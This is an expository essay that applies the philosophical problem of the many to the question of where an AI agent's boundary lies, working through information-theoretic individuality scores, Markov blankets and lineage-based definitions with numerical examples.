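# The problem of the many and the boundaries of AI agents

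## The puzzle: one cloud or millions?

The problem of the many is a puzzle in metaphysics about objects without sharp edges. Where there seems to be one such object, a huge number of slightly different collections of particles are equally good candidates for being it, and it is hard to say why they should not all count. Philosophers have discussed the puzzle since 1980, mostly using clouds, cats and people as examples. It also arises for agents, and it becomes a practical problem with AI because an AI system can consist of many cooperating programs with no obvious boundary around the agent.

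*Many, but almost one* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1993) starts from a single cloud in a clear sky. The cloud's edge looks sharp from the ground, but the cloud is a swarm of water droplets that thins out gradually, so it is unclear whether the outermost droplets are part of it. A boundary that includes one of these doubtful droplets is no better or worse than one that leaves it out, so a great many collections of droplets are equally good candidates for being the cloud. If all of them are clouds, the sky holds a great many clouds. If each is ruled out because others are equally good candidates, the sky holds none. Both conclusions conflict with the ordinary belief that there is one cloud.

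Each doubtful droplet can be included or left out independently of the others, so *n* doubtful droplets give 2ⁿ possible collections. Ten doubtful droplets give 1,024, and forty give more than a trillion.

### Unger's droplets and Geach's cats

The puzzle's name and its most influential version come from a 1980 paper by the American philosopher Peter Unger. That version does not depend on droplets whose membership in the cloud is doubtful. Unger later retold it in *The Mental Problems of the Many* with two droplets on opposite sides of the cloud. Two candidate clouds are identical except that one includes the left-hand droplet and the other includes the right-hand one instead. They have the same number of droplets and may have the same mass and volume, so neither is the better cloud. *Too Many Cats* (Jones, 2010), a doctoral thesis on the puzzle, estimates that such swaps yield at least 10¹²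 candidates, because millions of droplets lie on a typical cloud's boundary and each could be exchanged for any of the millions just outside it.

In the same year the British philosopher Peter Geach published a version about a cat, developed from a sophism of the medieval logician William of Sherwood. The blog post *Geach on the Cat on the Mat Problem* (2006) reproduces the passage. Tibbles, alone on a mat, has at least 1,000 hairs. Geach considers the whole mass of feline tissue, then that mass without the first hair, without the second, and so on to the 1,000th. Each of these lumps seems to be a cat, which puts 1,001 cats on the mat. Geach thought this absurd and concluded that the different lumps are all the same cat, because he held that things can be the same cat or the same lump but never simply the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* gives the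 usual objection that if two lumps are the same cat they should have the same parts, but these lumps differ by at least one hair.

### The puzzle restated for agents

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in ways that serve some goal. People and cats are agents. In AI, the word usually refers to a program that is built around a language model and can take actions such as running code or searching the web. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, which is the text and data it works from. In larger systems, an instance called the orchestrator divides up a task and directs other instances, called sub-agents, which send back their results.

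Suppose a system answers legal questions with an orchestrator, six sub-agents, a shared file of notes, a search tool and a small program that passes messages between them. The agent might include all of the notes, only the lines that some instance will read again, or none of them, and it might or might not include the message program. Each combination gives a different candidate, meaning a set of parts with some claim to be the agent. Candidates that share almost all their parts, such as two that differ by one line of notes, are near-coincident. Two candidates that differ by a whole sub-agent are closer to another of Lewis's examples, a house with and without its garage.

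The Stanford Encyclopedia entry sets the puzzle out as eight claims about clouds. They reduce to five about agents:

1. There is at least one agent here, and one of the candidates makes it up.
2. There is at most one agent here.
3. Each candidate makes up an object, and no two candidates make up the same object.
4. If one candidate makes up an agent, they all do.
5. If *x* and *y* are both agents here, and *x* is not identical to *y*, then there are at least two agents here.

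Some candidate makes up an agent (claim 1). Any other candidate makes up a different object (claim 3), and that object is also an agent (claim 4). There are then at least two agents (claim 5), which contradicts claim 2. Giving up any one of the five claims removes the contradiction, but each of them looks true.

Rejecting claim 3 achieves little if the only objection is that it is odd to suppose that any collection of droplets, or of files, makes up an object. Jones restates the argument without referring to such objects: these droplets together form a cloud, those droplets differ from them only minutely, so those droplets together form a cloud. Someone who thinks that only particles exist still has to say how many times over the particles form a cloud. (Jones's own solution is to deny the second half of claim 3, so that several portions of matter can make up the same cat at once.) Changing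 the kind of part doesn't help either. Squires (2024), in *A Hylomorphic Solution to the Problem of the Many*, notes that the argument works equally well for point particles. It even works for continuous matter: if 1% of a continuous cloud vanished, the remaining 99% would be a cloud, so it is hard to see why that 99% is not a cloud already.

### Why one candidate should bring in all the others

Most of the argument is therefore about claim 4. Philosophers have defended it in three ways.

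Geach's defence is to imagine removing the extra part. If we pluck hair number 17 from Tibbles, the lump that remains is plainly a cat. Plucking a hair does not create a cat, so the lump must have been a cat beforehand. This assumes that whether something is a cat depends only on the thing itself and not on its surroundings, and there is little reason to grant that. A committee of nine is still a committee after one member resigns, yet nobody infers that it had contained nine committees of eight all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case in which more droplets gather around an existing cloud. The old collection of droplets has not changed in itself, but it is now only part of a cloud. Lewis replies that plucking the hair turns the lump from a part of Tibbles into the whole of Tibbles, so no new cat appears and there need not have been a hidden one. His reply relies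 on the idea that things have parts in time as well as in space, which Geach rejected.

Unger's main argument appeals to resemblance. Some candidate is a typical cloud, anything that differs only minutely from a typical cloud is a cloud, and all the other candidates differ from it only minutely. The second premise is false as stated. The philosopher Hud Hudson observed that a cloud plus one atom of the British Museum differs from the cloud by a single atom and is clearly not a cloud. Jones replies that the premise only needs to be restricted to things that differ minutely in the respects that matter to being a cloud. A gap of several miles is a large difference in those respects, so the restricted premise excludes the cloud plus the museum atom but still includes a candidate that differs by a droplet at the edge. The restricted premise is hard to resist because it seems to be part of what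 "typical" means, but it could still be false. Jones compares it with the principle that every description picks out a set, which seemed just as obvious until Russell's paradox refuted it.

The third defence does not rely on resemblance, and it is the hardest to refute. If exactly one candidate is the cloud, something must single it out, and Unger called this missing something a selection principle. One possible principle is that no large part of a cloud is itself a cloud, so only the largest candidate qualifies. But in Unger's swapped pair, neither candidate contains the other, so the principle rules out neither. Another possible principle is that two clouds never overlap massively, but this allows at most one cloud without determining which candidate it is.

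Some philosophers resist the argument by holding that vague words have exact limits that nobody can know, so something could select one candidate as the cloud even if no one can state the principle. Supervaluationists, whose method Lewis adopts, accept that nothing selects a candidate. They consider every sharpening of the word "cloud", meaning every way of making it exact that respects its settled uses. Each sharpening makes exactly one candidate the cloud, so "There is exactly one cloud" is true on all of them, even though no candidate can truly be called the cloud.

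For agents, the demand for a selection principle matters most, because a mathematical method that scores candidates looks like the principle Unger could not find. It would serve as that principle if one candidate scored clearly better than the others.

### Heaps, moulting cats and exact copies

The puzzle differs from the paradox of the heap, or sorites, though the two are easy to confuse. In the sorites, removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so after enough removals a single grain is a heap. That argument needs a long chain of small steps from a clear case to a clear non-case, whereas the problem of the many needs only one step. As Jones explains, Unger's premise goes from a typical cloud to the conclusion that its near neighbour is a cloud. It does not follow that the neighbour is typical, so the premise cannot be applied again. Unger's swapped candidates are also exact equals,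 whereas each heap in the sorites is a slightly worse candidate than the one before.

Vagueness may still be a large part of the puzzle. Lewis's version begins with things that are neither definitely part of an object nor definitely outside it. Unger's version is about why one candidate should count as the object rather than any of the others, and Unger maintains that this question would arise even if every boundary were exact. Jones argues that whether these are one puzzle or two depends on what vagueness is.

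The puzzle is that there are many candidates at a single moment, not that things change over time. Lewis's other examples include a rusting nail and a cat shedding in spring, but slow change matters in these cases only because it leaves some parts half attached at any given moment. Similarly, asking which candidate is the agent now is different from asking whether tomorrow's system will be the same agent as today's.

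Counting exact copies is a separate problem that has nothing to do with fuzzy edges. Two instances of one model, started on separate machines with the same prompt, may produce identical text, but they share no running parts. Lewis describes a scale from complete identity to complete separateness, where things share no parts at all. Near-coincident candidates lie close to the identity end, and separate copies lie at the other end. One can still ask whether a thousand copies are a thousand agents or one, much as one can count newspapers by the copy or by the title.

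### Unger's denial and four other answers

In 1980 Unger answered the puzzle by denying claim 1. The concept of a cloud, Unger argued, rests on presuppositions that cannot all be true, so nothing satisfies it and there are no clouds. By the same reasoning there are no stones, cats or people. This is very hard to believe, and it also makes it difficult to talk about whatever is left, since "that cloud" may not refer to anything if there are no clouds. Unger has since abandoned the view and now treats his own existence as beyond dispute. Some readers will find it easier to say that a computer contains no agents than that the sky contains no clouds. They may be right about particular systems, but they cannot use Unger's argument to show it unless they also accept that there are no people.

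No other answer has won general agreement. Hudson surveyed the field in 2001 and, as Squires reports, called his own proposal "the least unappealing of a great host of unappealing alternatives". Four answers matter most for agents:

- There is one agent with an indeterminate boundary: each sharpening of "agent" picks out exactly one candidate, and no fact favours one sharpening over the rest.
- There are many agents, and people say "one" because they usually count things as one when they share almost all their parts. As late as its 2014 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* (2003) listed no serious defender of the claim that there really are many clouds; the current text names three.
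- Purpose or agreement fixes the boundary, so an engineer and a court might draw it in different places without either being mistaken.
- There is one exact boundary, which people may be unable to discover.

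## How a measure of individuality returns a million near-equal boundaries

The selection principle that Unger found missing might be a boundary score, a number from a formal method that measures how good an agent or individual a candidate is. One such score comes from theoretical biology. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) wanted to find living individuals without relying on membranes, genes or reproduction. They imagine visitors to an exoplanet who can take many measurements but have little idea what kind of life to expect. They define an individual as a collection of processes whose present state carries a lot of information about its own future state. Cells, ant colonies and societies could all qualify, to different degrees. The definition does not depend on biology, so it applies equally well to the files and processes of an AI system.

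### Mutual information

The score is built on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a coin that always lands heads has none. If one of two outcomes has probability *p*, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The mutual information between X and Y is the uncertainty about Y, minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X:

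I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the same quantity for someone who already knows Z.

If one bit of computer memory is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and flips with probability 0.01 at each step, someone who has not looked at it has 1 bit of uncertainty about its next value. Seeing its present value reduces that uncertainty to h(0.01) = 0.081 bits, because the only unknown left is whether it will flip. The mutual information between the present value and the next one is the difference, 0.919 bits.

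### Autonomy and non-closure

Krakauer and colleagues divide the variables they have measured into a system S and an environment E, which is everything else. Sₙ and Eₙ are the present states of the two, and Sₙ₊₁ is the system's next state. The first division can be arbitrary. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, counts 2ᵐ − 2 ways to divide *m* variables into a system and an environment, which for 120 variables is more than 10³⁶. Three measures then describe each division:

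- Autonomy, A* = I(Sₙ; Sₙ₊₁), is the information that the system's present state carries about its next state.
- A second version of autonomy, A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), includes only what the system's present state adds for someone who already knows the environment.
- Non-closure, nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), is what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system. A system with zero non-closure is informationally closed. The environment may still act on it, as long as the system's own state already predicts the effect.

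One identity links them:

A* + nC = A + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ).

A* + nC and A + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ) both equal the total information that system and environment together carry about the system's next state. A* includes information that the system and the environment both hold, while A excludes it and I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ) includes it instead. Suppose each consists of one bit, and the two bits are always equal and never change. Either bit predicts the system's next state perfectly, so A* is 1 and nC is 0, while A is 0 and I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ) is 1. Suppose instead that the environment is a fresh coin toss at every step, and the system's next bit is 1 exactly when its present bit differs from the coin. Neither bit predicts the next one by itself, but together they determine it, so A* is 0 and nC is 1, while A is 1 and I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ) is 0.

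In the 2020 journal version of *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues associate A* with organisms and A with colonies, such as those of microbes, which hold little information about their surroundings and depend on constant interaction with them.

### Enlarging the system until prediction stops improving

To find a boundary, Krakauer and colleagues start with a provisional system and let it grow:

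1. Choose the variables and the time step, and record how the variables change.
2. Assign some variables to the system and the rest to the environment, and calculate A* and nC.
3. Move a further variable, or a group of them, from the environment into the system and recalculate.
4. If A* rises and nC falls, keep the addition, because it was probably part of the individual. If A* does not rise, the addition was needless.
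5. Stop at the largest set that no further addition improves.

In their illustration, someone who starts with an animal's motor system and adds its metabolism and behaviour should predict it much better. Adding the limbs of a second animal should not help.

The difficulty is in step 4. Call the added variables ΔS. The autonomy of the enlarged system is

A*′ = A* + I(ΔSₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Sₙ₊₁) + I(Sₙ₊₁, ΔSₙ₊₁; ΔSₙ | Sₙ).

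Both added terms are mutual informations, so neither can be negative. A* and A therefore never fall as the system grows. Non-closure (nC) can rise or fall, because an addition brings some outside influences into the system but may itself be open to new ones. Once the system includes everything, though, no environment is left and nC is zero. The whole world therefore has the highest possible A* and the lowest possible nC.

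Without a further rule, growth stops only where an addition contributes exactly nothing, and in a real system most things are at least weakly related. In 2020, Krakauer and colleagues acknowledged that their two autonomy measures are "not sufficient to detect the precise boundaries between individuals". They wrote that precise boundaries would need a penalty on size, but did not propose one.

The simplest penalty for adding units is a tolerance, a difference in score below which two candidates count as equally good. The system stops growing when the next unit would raise the score by less than the tolerance. Other accounts need a similar number. Bourrat objects that Krakauer and colleagues consider only a prediction's accuracy and not the measurement and computation it requires. On Bourrat's own account, a group of parts may count as an individual if treating it as a single thing keeps the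 prediction error below a threshold that depends on the context. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, follows causal lineages instead, but notes that without some constraint the whole configuration would trivially be one individual. Doubrovinski's constraints include a limit on how far a region may exceed the smallest region that would suffice.

### The 120-unit example

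A small example shows how much depends on the tolerance. A system has 120 one-bit units. The first 100 form a core. They are independent of one another, and each flips with probability 0.01 per step. The other 20 form a fringe. Each fringe bit is paired with a different core bit and, at every step, copies that bit's current value with a 0.4 probability of error. Fringe bits affect nothing. The core could be an AI agent's working memory, and the fringe its logs and caches, which nothing reads back.

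Each core bit contributes 1 − h(0.01) bits to A*. The core bits are independent, so their contributions add, and the core alone scores 100 × (1 − h(0.01)) = 91.921 bits.

Adding one fringe bit to the core raises A* slightly. The bit's present value doesn't improve any prediction, since the core already predicts everything that is predictable. But its next value is a noisy copy of a core bit's present value, so the enlarged system can predict slightly more of its own future. The fringe bit's next value differs from the core bit's present value with probability 0.4. It differs from the core bit's next value with probability 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.402, because the core bit may have flipped. The gain in A* is the difference between the two uncertainties, h(0.402) − h(0.4) = 0.00116 bits.

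Adding all 20 fringe bits to the core raises the score by 0.023 bits, to 91.944. Any selection of fringe bits can join the core, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidates, from the core alone to the core with all 20. The best scores about 0.025% higher than the worst. All of them contain the same 100 core units, and none has more than 120 units in total. Non-closure is zero for every candidate, so it cannot separate them either.

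With a tolerance of 0, the procedure includes every fringe bit, and the boundary encloses 120 units. Raising the tolerance to 0.002 bits per unit excludes all the fringe bits and leaves 100 units inside the boundary.

A tolerance of 0 does not require anyone to pick a number, but it makes anything that passively records the core part of the agent. A monitor in another building would qualify if it copied one core bit with the same error, because it would add the same 0.00116 bits.

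The case for the 100-unit answer is stronger, because every tolerance between 0.00116 and 0.919 bits per unit produces it. But this agreement depends on the example having no units between core and fringe. Real memory lasts for very different lengths of time. An independent bit would add 0.531 bits if it flips with probability 0.1 per step, 0.119 if the probability is 0.3, and 0.007 if it is 0.45. In a system that contains all three kinds of bit, different tolerances in that range would produce different boundaries.

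A tolerance can also apply to complete candidates instead of single additions. The near-optimal set contains every candidate whose score lies within the tolerance of the best score, and its size in the example depends on the tolerance as follows:

| Tolerance, in bits below the best score | Candidates in the near-optimal set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 263,950 |
| 0.024 to 0.919 | 1,048,576 |

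The two uses of a tolerance can disagree. With a tolerance of 0.002 bits, the core counts as equal to the core plus one fringe bit, which counts as equal to the core plus two, and so on up to all 120 units. But the core scores 0.023 bits less than all 120 units, which is more than ten times the tolerance. Differences that are each within the tolerance can add up to one that exceeds it, as in the sorites paradox.

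### Where the multiplicity comes from

A formal method can return many boundaries because of exact ties, flat optima, free parameters or estimation error. These need different remedies. The example contains the first three, and estimation error appears as soon as someone works from data.

Exact ties arise because the fringe bits are interchangeable. Candidates with the same number of fringe bits have the same score, so the million candidates have only 21 scores, and the 184,756 candidates with ten fringe bits all tie. As with the clouds in Unger's swapped droplets case, none of the tied candidates is better than another. Bourrat suggests separating tied candidates by testing them over longer and shorter time steps, and thinks it implausible that they would tie at every timescale. In this example they do tie at every timescale, because the fringe bits are always interchangeable. Two real log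 files are unlikely to be interchangeable in this way, so Bourrat's test may often work in practice.

Correcting for size can create more ties. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues, 2025) calculates A* for groups of species in simulated ecosystems. It divides each score by the number of species, because estimates of mutual information become biased as the number of variables grows. In the 120-unit example, dividing by size excludes the fringe, since every fringe unit lowers the average. But every core unit contributes the same 0.919 bits, so all non-empty subsets of the core tie for first place. There are about 10³⁰ such subsets, and many pairs of them share no units.

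At a flat optimum, the scores differ by too little to matter. In the example, the best candidate scores only 0.025% higher than the core, and it is hard to believe that such a margin decides what the agent is. Something similar can happen when researchers use the measure. Rajpal and colleagues found that, at low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher per species than single species did. At mutation rates of 0.03 and 0.04, this advantage flattened out, although groups still scored higher than single species.

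Network scientists have a closely related problem. Modularity scores how well a division of a network into groups matches its densely connected clusters. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, showed that it typically gives high scores to an exponential number of divisions, with no clear maximum. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) treats this as a structural feature of modularity and adds that different algorithms may return very different divisions of the same network. In that respect the network problem is worse than the 120-unit example, where all the high-scoring candidates share the same core.

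The tolerance is one free parameter, and there are others. Each of the following changes moves the boundary in the example, although the system itself stays the same:

- *Grouping.* If the 20 fringe bits count as one log file, the file adds 0.023 bits as a single unit. A tolerance of 0.002 bits per unit, which excluded the fringe bits one by one, now lets them all in.
- *Time step.* Over ten steps instead of one, the core's score falls to 55.9 bits and each fringe bit adds only about 0.0001 bits. With a tolerance of 0.001 bits per unit, the boundary contains 120 units at one step and 100 at ten.
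- *Choice of measure.* Under A, moving a fringe bit into the system adds 0.028 bits, about 24 times as much as under A*. A fringe bit left outside holds a faint trace of the core's past, and A credits the environment with whatever that trace predicts. A tolerance of 0.002 bits per unit therefore gives 100 units under A* and 120 under A.

Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of time scale is critical and that they have not explained how to identify the best variables. They expect the search for individuals to show which choices are good. In the example it does not, because each of these settings gives a definite boundary and the results give no reason to prefer one.

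Estimation error, by contrast, concerns the data rather than the system. The scores above use exact probabilities, but an engineer studying a real AI system would have to estimate them from a record of its behaviour. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information, if it must hold for every possible distribution, requires a sample that grows exponentially with the size of the bound. For a score near 92 bits, no realistic record would be long enough unless the engineer could assume something about the system, such as that the core bits are independent.

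Estimates can also be badly wrong at much lower values. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports tests on data with a true mutual information of 4 bits. The best version of one method gave 3.51 bits from 16,384 samples but only 1.14 bits from 256. Two versions of another method gave 131 and 412 bits from the larger sample. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared three families of estimators and found that each beat the others in some settings, so no single method is the safe choice.

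Even an engineer who knew that the core bits were independent, and could score each one separately with its copy, would struggle to detect a gain of 0.00116 bits. After 1,000 steps, the simplest estimate, which treats observed frequencies as probabilities, would show an average gain of about 0.006 bits for a bit of pure noise, roughly five times what a real fringe bit adds. A longer record would reduce this error but not remove the exact ties, the flat optimum or the free parameters.

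### A core with nothing to hold it together

Most people would expect an agent's parts to work together, but the 100 core bits in this example never interact. They score well as a group only because each bit predicts itself well, and any smaller selection of core bits is just as closed to its environment. Rajpal and colleagues also used a measure, related to integrated information, that takes what the whole predicts and subtracts what the parts predict separately. For this core, the result is exactly zero.

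A* also cannot separate two unrelated agents. If a second, unrelated core of 100 bits were running on another machine, adding it would raise A* by another 91.921 bits and leave nC at zero. Any tolerance low enough to include the first core would also include the second.

The remark by Krakauer and colleagues about a second animal's limbs suggests a stricter rule, which keeps an addition only if it improves prediction of the system as it was before. Their formula for A* also counts prediction of the added part. Under the stricter rule, the fringe contributes nothing, and a search that starts from the whole core stops there even with a tolerance of 0. But core bits don't help predict one another either, so a search that starts from a single core bit stops at that bit, and the example contains 100 one-bit individuals. The sharp line around the core also depends on the fringe having no effect.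 If the agent reread a log line even occasionally, that line would improve prediction slightly, and someone would again have to decide how much improvement is enough.

Making the core bits interact would give a reason to treat the core as one thing, but would not remove the million candidates. No matter how the core bits affect one another, a copy with an error rate of 0.4 carries at most 1 − h(0.4) = 0.029 bits about its original. Twenty such copies that affect nothing can therefore add at most 0.58 bits to A*. A tightly connected core that scored 92 bits would still have 1,048,576 candidates around it, with scores within about 0.6% of one another.

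## Other ways of drawing the boundary, and what they leave open

A* gives a million near-equal boundaries in the 120-unit example, and other formal methods have the same problem. Some look for a layer of states that screens the inside of an agent from the outside, and others look for a region whose changes carry forward in time. One of these methods, however, yields a count that is much more stable than the boundaries themselves.

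### Many blankets on one chain

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside and the outside statistically independent for anyone who knows its values. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea in the 1980s as a tool for probabilistic inference. If z stands for the inside variables, s for the outside ones and b for the blanket, then b is a Markov blanket when

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b).

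Equivalently, the conditional mutual information I(z; s | b) is zero. Someone who knows b learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside, and vice versa.

The free energy principle, a theory of self-organising systems developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats such a blanket as the boundary of a thing. In *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024) call an inside together with its blanket a "particle", which can be as large as a person or a planet. The blanket has a sensory part, which the inside does not directly influence, and an active part, which the outside does not directly influence. For an AI agent, these would be roughly its inputs and outputs.

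Suppose five variables form a chain, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ → X₅, in which each is a noisy copy of the one before. Any variable in the middle screens what lies to its left from what lies to its right, so the chain has several blankets:

| Inside | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₂ | X₃, X₄, X₅ |
| X₁, X₂ | X₃ | X₄, X₅ |
| X₃ | X₂, X₄ | X₁, X₅ |
| X₄, X₅ | X₃ | X₁, X₂ |

If something must remain outside, the chain can be divided in 14 ways when the blanket must be as small as possible, and in 36 ways when it may include spare variables. The second and fourth rows have the same blanket, so a blanket does not determine which side is the inside.

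Many divisions of the same system can satisfy the definition of a Markov blanket. In a chain of 1,000 variables, the first 500 have the 501st as their blanket, and the first 501 have the 502nd. The two resulting particles differ by only one variable. The conditional mutual information I(z; s | b) is exactly zero for both, so no choice of tolerance will separate them.

### Too many blankets or none

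The philosopher Andy Clark remarked in 2017 that a system can have several such boundaries at once. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) make a fuller objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, where they argue that nobody can identify a blanket before deciding what is inside it. In their example network of 20 variables, the blanket consists of six particular variables if variable 10 is the inside, and of a different set if variable 9 is. Friston's best-known simulation, of particles in a "primordial soup", depends on a similar choice, because it takes the eight most densely connected units as the inside before tracing their blanket.

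Bruineberg and colleagues also show that a blanket can include things nobody would count as part of the agent. A spinal neuron may fire because the brain sends a command or because a doctor's hammer strikes the knee. Anyone who knows that the neuron fired and that no hammer struck the knee can infer the command. Because the two causes carry information about each other in this way, a blanket around the command has to include the hammer strike.

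The opposite worry is that real systems may have no exact blankets. In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) measured I(z; s | b) in two six-variable systems whose inside and outside had no direct connection. In one of them, a network of binary units, the value was zero at thermodynamic equilibrium, as a blanket requires. Away from equilibrium, where living things operate, it was above zero and tended to grow with the distance from equilibrium. Influence that passed through the blanket earlier can leave traces on both sides that the blanket's present state does not reveal. Knowing the blanket's whole history can solve this problem, and Sandved-Smith and Da Costa define their blankets over whole histories instead of momentary states. But the thousand-variable chain still has just as many blankets when each variable is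 a whole history.

Another reply is to relax the definition. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, answers a related criticism by citing a proof that, as systems grow larger, nearly all of them have "soft" blankets, which let a little information through. A blanket index, which measures the distance from a perfect blanket, tends to zero as size increases. But this requires deciding how much leakage to tolerate. If, given the blanket's state, an inside bit and an outside bit are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 but agree 51% of the time, the leak is about 0.0003 bits. The strict definition finds no boundary there, while a relaxed one could find boundaries almost everywhere, which is the same choice between none and too many that Lewis's cloud presents.

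### Choosing the simplest description

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, largely accept the objection, which they credit to Bruineberg and colleagues, that many interesting systems have many blankets. They note that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment, and that the number of blankets grows combinatorially with the number of elements. Allowing boundaries to move, as a flame or an organism requires, adds many more. They respond by adding a second principle, Occam's razor, under which they prefer the division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

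Their algorithm applies the razor in four steps:

1. Label each observed element at each moment as inside, boundary or environment. An element cannot move directly between the inside and the environment.
2. Summarise each group with a few hidden variables, and let the inside and the environment affect each other only through the boundary.
3. Re-estimate the labels from the summaries and the summaries from the labels, alternating between the two.
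4. Repeat the whole procedure at least ten times and keep the run with the best score. The score rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity.

Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on four simulated systems and found that it could divide the same system in more than one way. For Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that knock one another back and forth, it commonly found two solutions. In one, the object is whichever balls are moving and the environment is the balls at rest. In the other, the balls at rest are the boundary, the moving balls on one side are the object, and those on the other side are the environment.

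With a burning fuse, the algorithm usually picked out the flame, but some runs picked out the burned stretch behind it, which scored worse. In the third system, the Lorenz attractor, a single point moves chaotically between two regions. The algorithm labelled the point "object" in one region and "environment" in the other, and swapping the labels would have made no difference. In a simulated cell, the algorithm was allowed up to 11 objects and used five: a disordered early state, two stages of the membrane and two stages of the nucleus. Someone counting the cell's parts at one moment would not count two stages of one membrane as two things.

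Occam's razor can favour the flame over the ash because the two choices lead to very different descriptions of the fuse, but it helps much less with a few doubtful elements at the edge. The algorithm gives each element a probability for each label and treats the elements' labels separately. If 20 elements each had roughly even odds of being boundary or environment, more than a million complete labellings would be about equally probable. Choosing the most likely label for each element would give one sharp boundary, but the rest of these labellings would be almost as good. This is less of a problem for Beck and Ramstead, who claim only that good labels help with prediction, than for someone who wants to know how many agents there are.

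### Entities as patterns in time

Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, takes a different approach, developed with Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani, which does not start by dividing the world into inside and outside. It looks for patterns, meaning particular values of particular variables at particular times. A pattern is an entity if, however one splits it up, the whole is more probable than it would be if the parts were independent. Its score is the lowest value, over all possible splits, of

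log₂ [p(whole) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …)].

Even one bit of memory can contain a great many entities. Suppose a bit flips with probability 0.01 per step and is 0 at 20 successive moments. Every selection of two or more of those moments passes the test, because a 0 at one moment makes a 0 at any other more likely. That gives 2²⁰ − 21 = 1,048,555 overlapping entities. All 190 unbroken stretches of two or more moments tie at 0.986 bits, so the score cannot be used to choose one entity. The weakest split of any such stretch is a single cut, across which the bit repeats with probability 0.99, compared with 0.5 if the two sides were independent.

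Overlap matters if entities are to be agents. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) extends the approach to action and perception, and notes that an entity's perception is uniquely defined only if entities do not interpenetrate. The million entities in this bit do interpenetrate, so the theory would need a further rule to choose among them.

### Lineages and the four-way split

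Doubrovinski also follows patterns through time, but tests them by changing a region and seeing where the change arrives. The setting is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. Intervention matters because passive observation cannot always tell individuals apart. Doubrovinski constructs two automata that each contain two exact copies of a pattern and that run identically. In one, a change to the first copy would later reach the second, and in the other it never would. (The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text, under Doubrovinski's direction.)

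A lineage is a sequence of regions, one per time step. At a threshold of *k* bits it must meet two conditions:

- *Continuity.* Given the contents of one region, a program of at most *k* bits can compute the contents of the next, and the same holds in reverse.
- *Integrity.* If someone replaces the contents of an earlier region, a later region allows the replacement to be recovered with at most *k* further bits. This must hold for at least three quarters of all possible replacements, and *k* bits must also be enough to locate the later region.

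Two lineages belong to the same individual at a given time if changes can still pass from one to the other, directly or through other lineages. Otherwise, they are two individuals, even if their contents are identical.

These conditions do not fix a region's exact outline. Any large, simple region that contains a suitable small one will also carry its changes, so Doubrovinski requires a descendant region to be connected and "nearly minimal" in size, with a tolerance of up to λ bits above the smallest suitable region. At each time step, fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ regions can qualify, or fewer than 1,048,576 for *k* = 19. The limit on program length excludes most arbitrary selections of edge cells, since it takes about 40 bits to specify an arbitrary subset of 40 cells. But it still allows simple variants, such as the same region with one extra cell at a corner.

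The main theorem concerns the parity rule, under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours were 1, and 0 otherwise. The parent is any pattern in a square of side *q*, with zeros everywhere else. Its information travels outwards in four fronts, squares of the same size that move north, south, east and west at one cell per step. The outermost column of the eastern front is always a copy of the parent's easternmost column, because only a straight path is short enough to connect them. One can work out the next column from that one, and so on inwards, so each front determines the whole parent.

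By step *q*, the fronts are four separate individuals. Changes spread by at most one cell per step, so a change to one front can never reach another. This four-way split holds for every threshold from a fixed constant up to *q*² minus another constant. Doubrovinski treats the length of such a range as a degree of individuality, so a split is more robust if it holds over a wider range of thresholds. The parent contains *q*² bits, so this split persists over nearly the whole range that its size allows. For a small square, though, the two constants could leave no thresholds between them.

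The exact regions remain undetermined even where the number of fronts is settled. If a parent has side 1,000, with *k* = 100 and λ = 200, and we ignore the constants, Doubrovinski's second theorem implies that every descendant region at step 2,048 meets exactly one front, contains at least 999,700 of that front's million cells, and has at most 1,000,200 cells in total. Any two descendant regions at the same front therefore nearly coincide, sharing at least 999,400 cells, but the theorem does not determine which of them is the individual.

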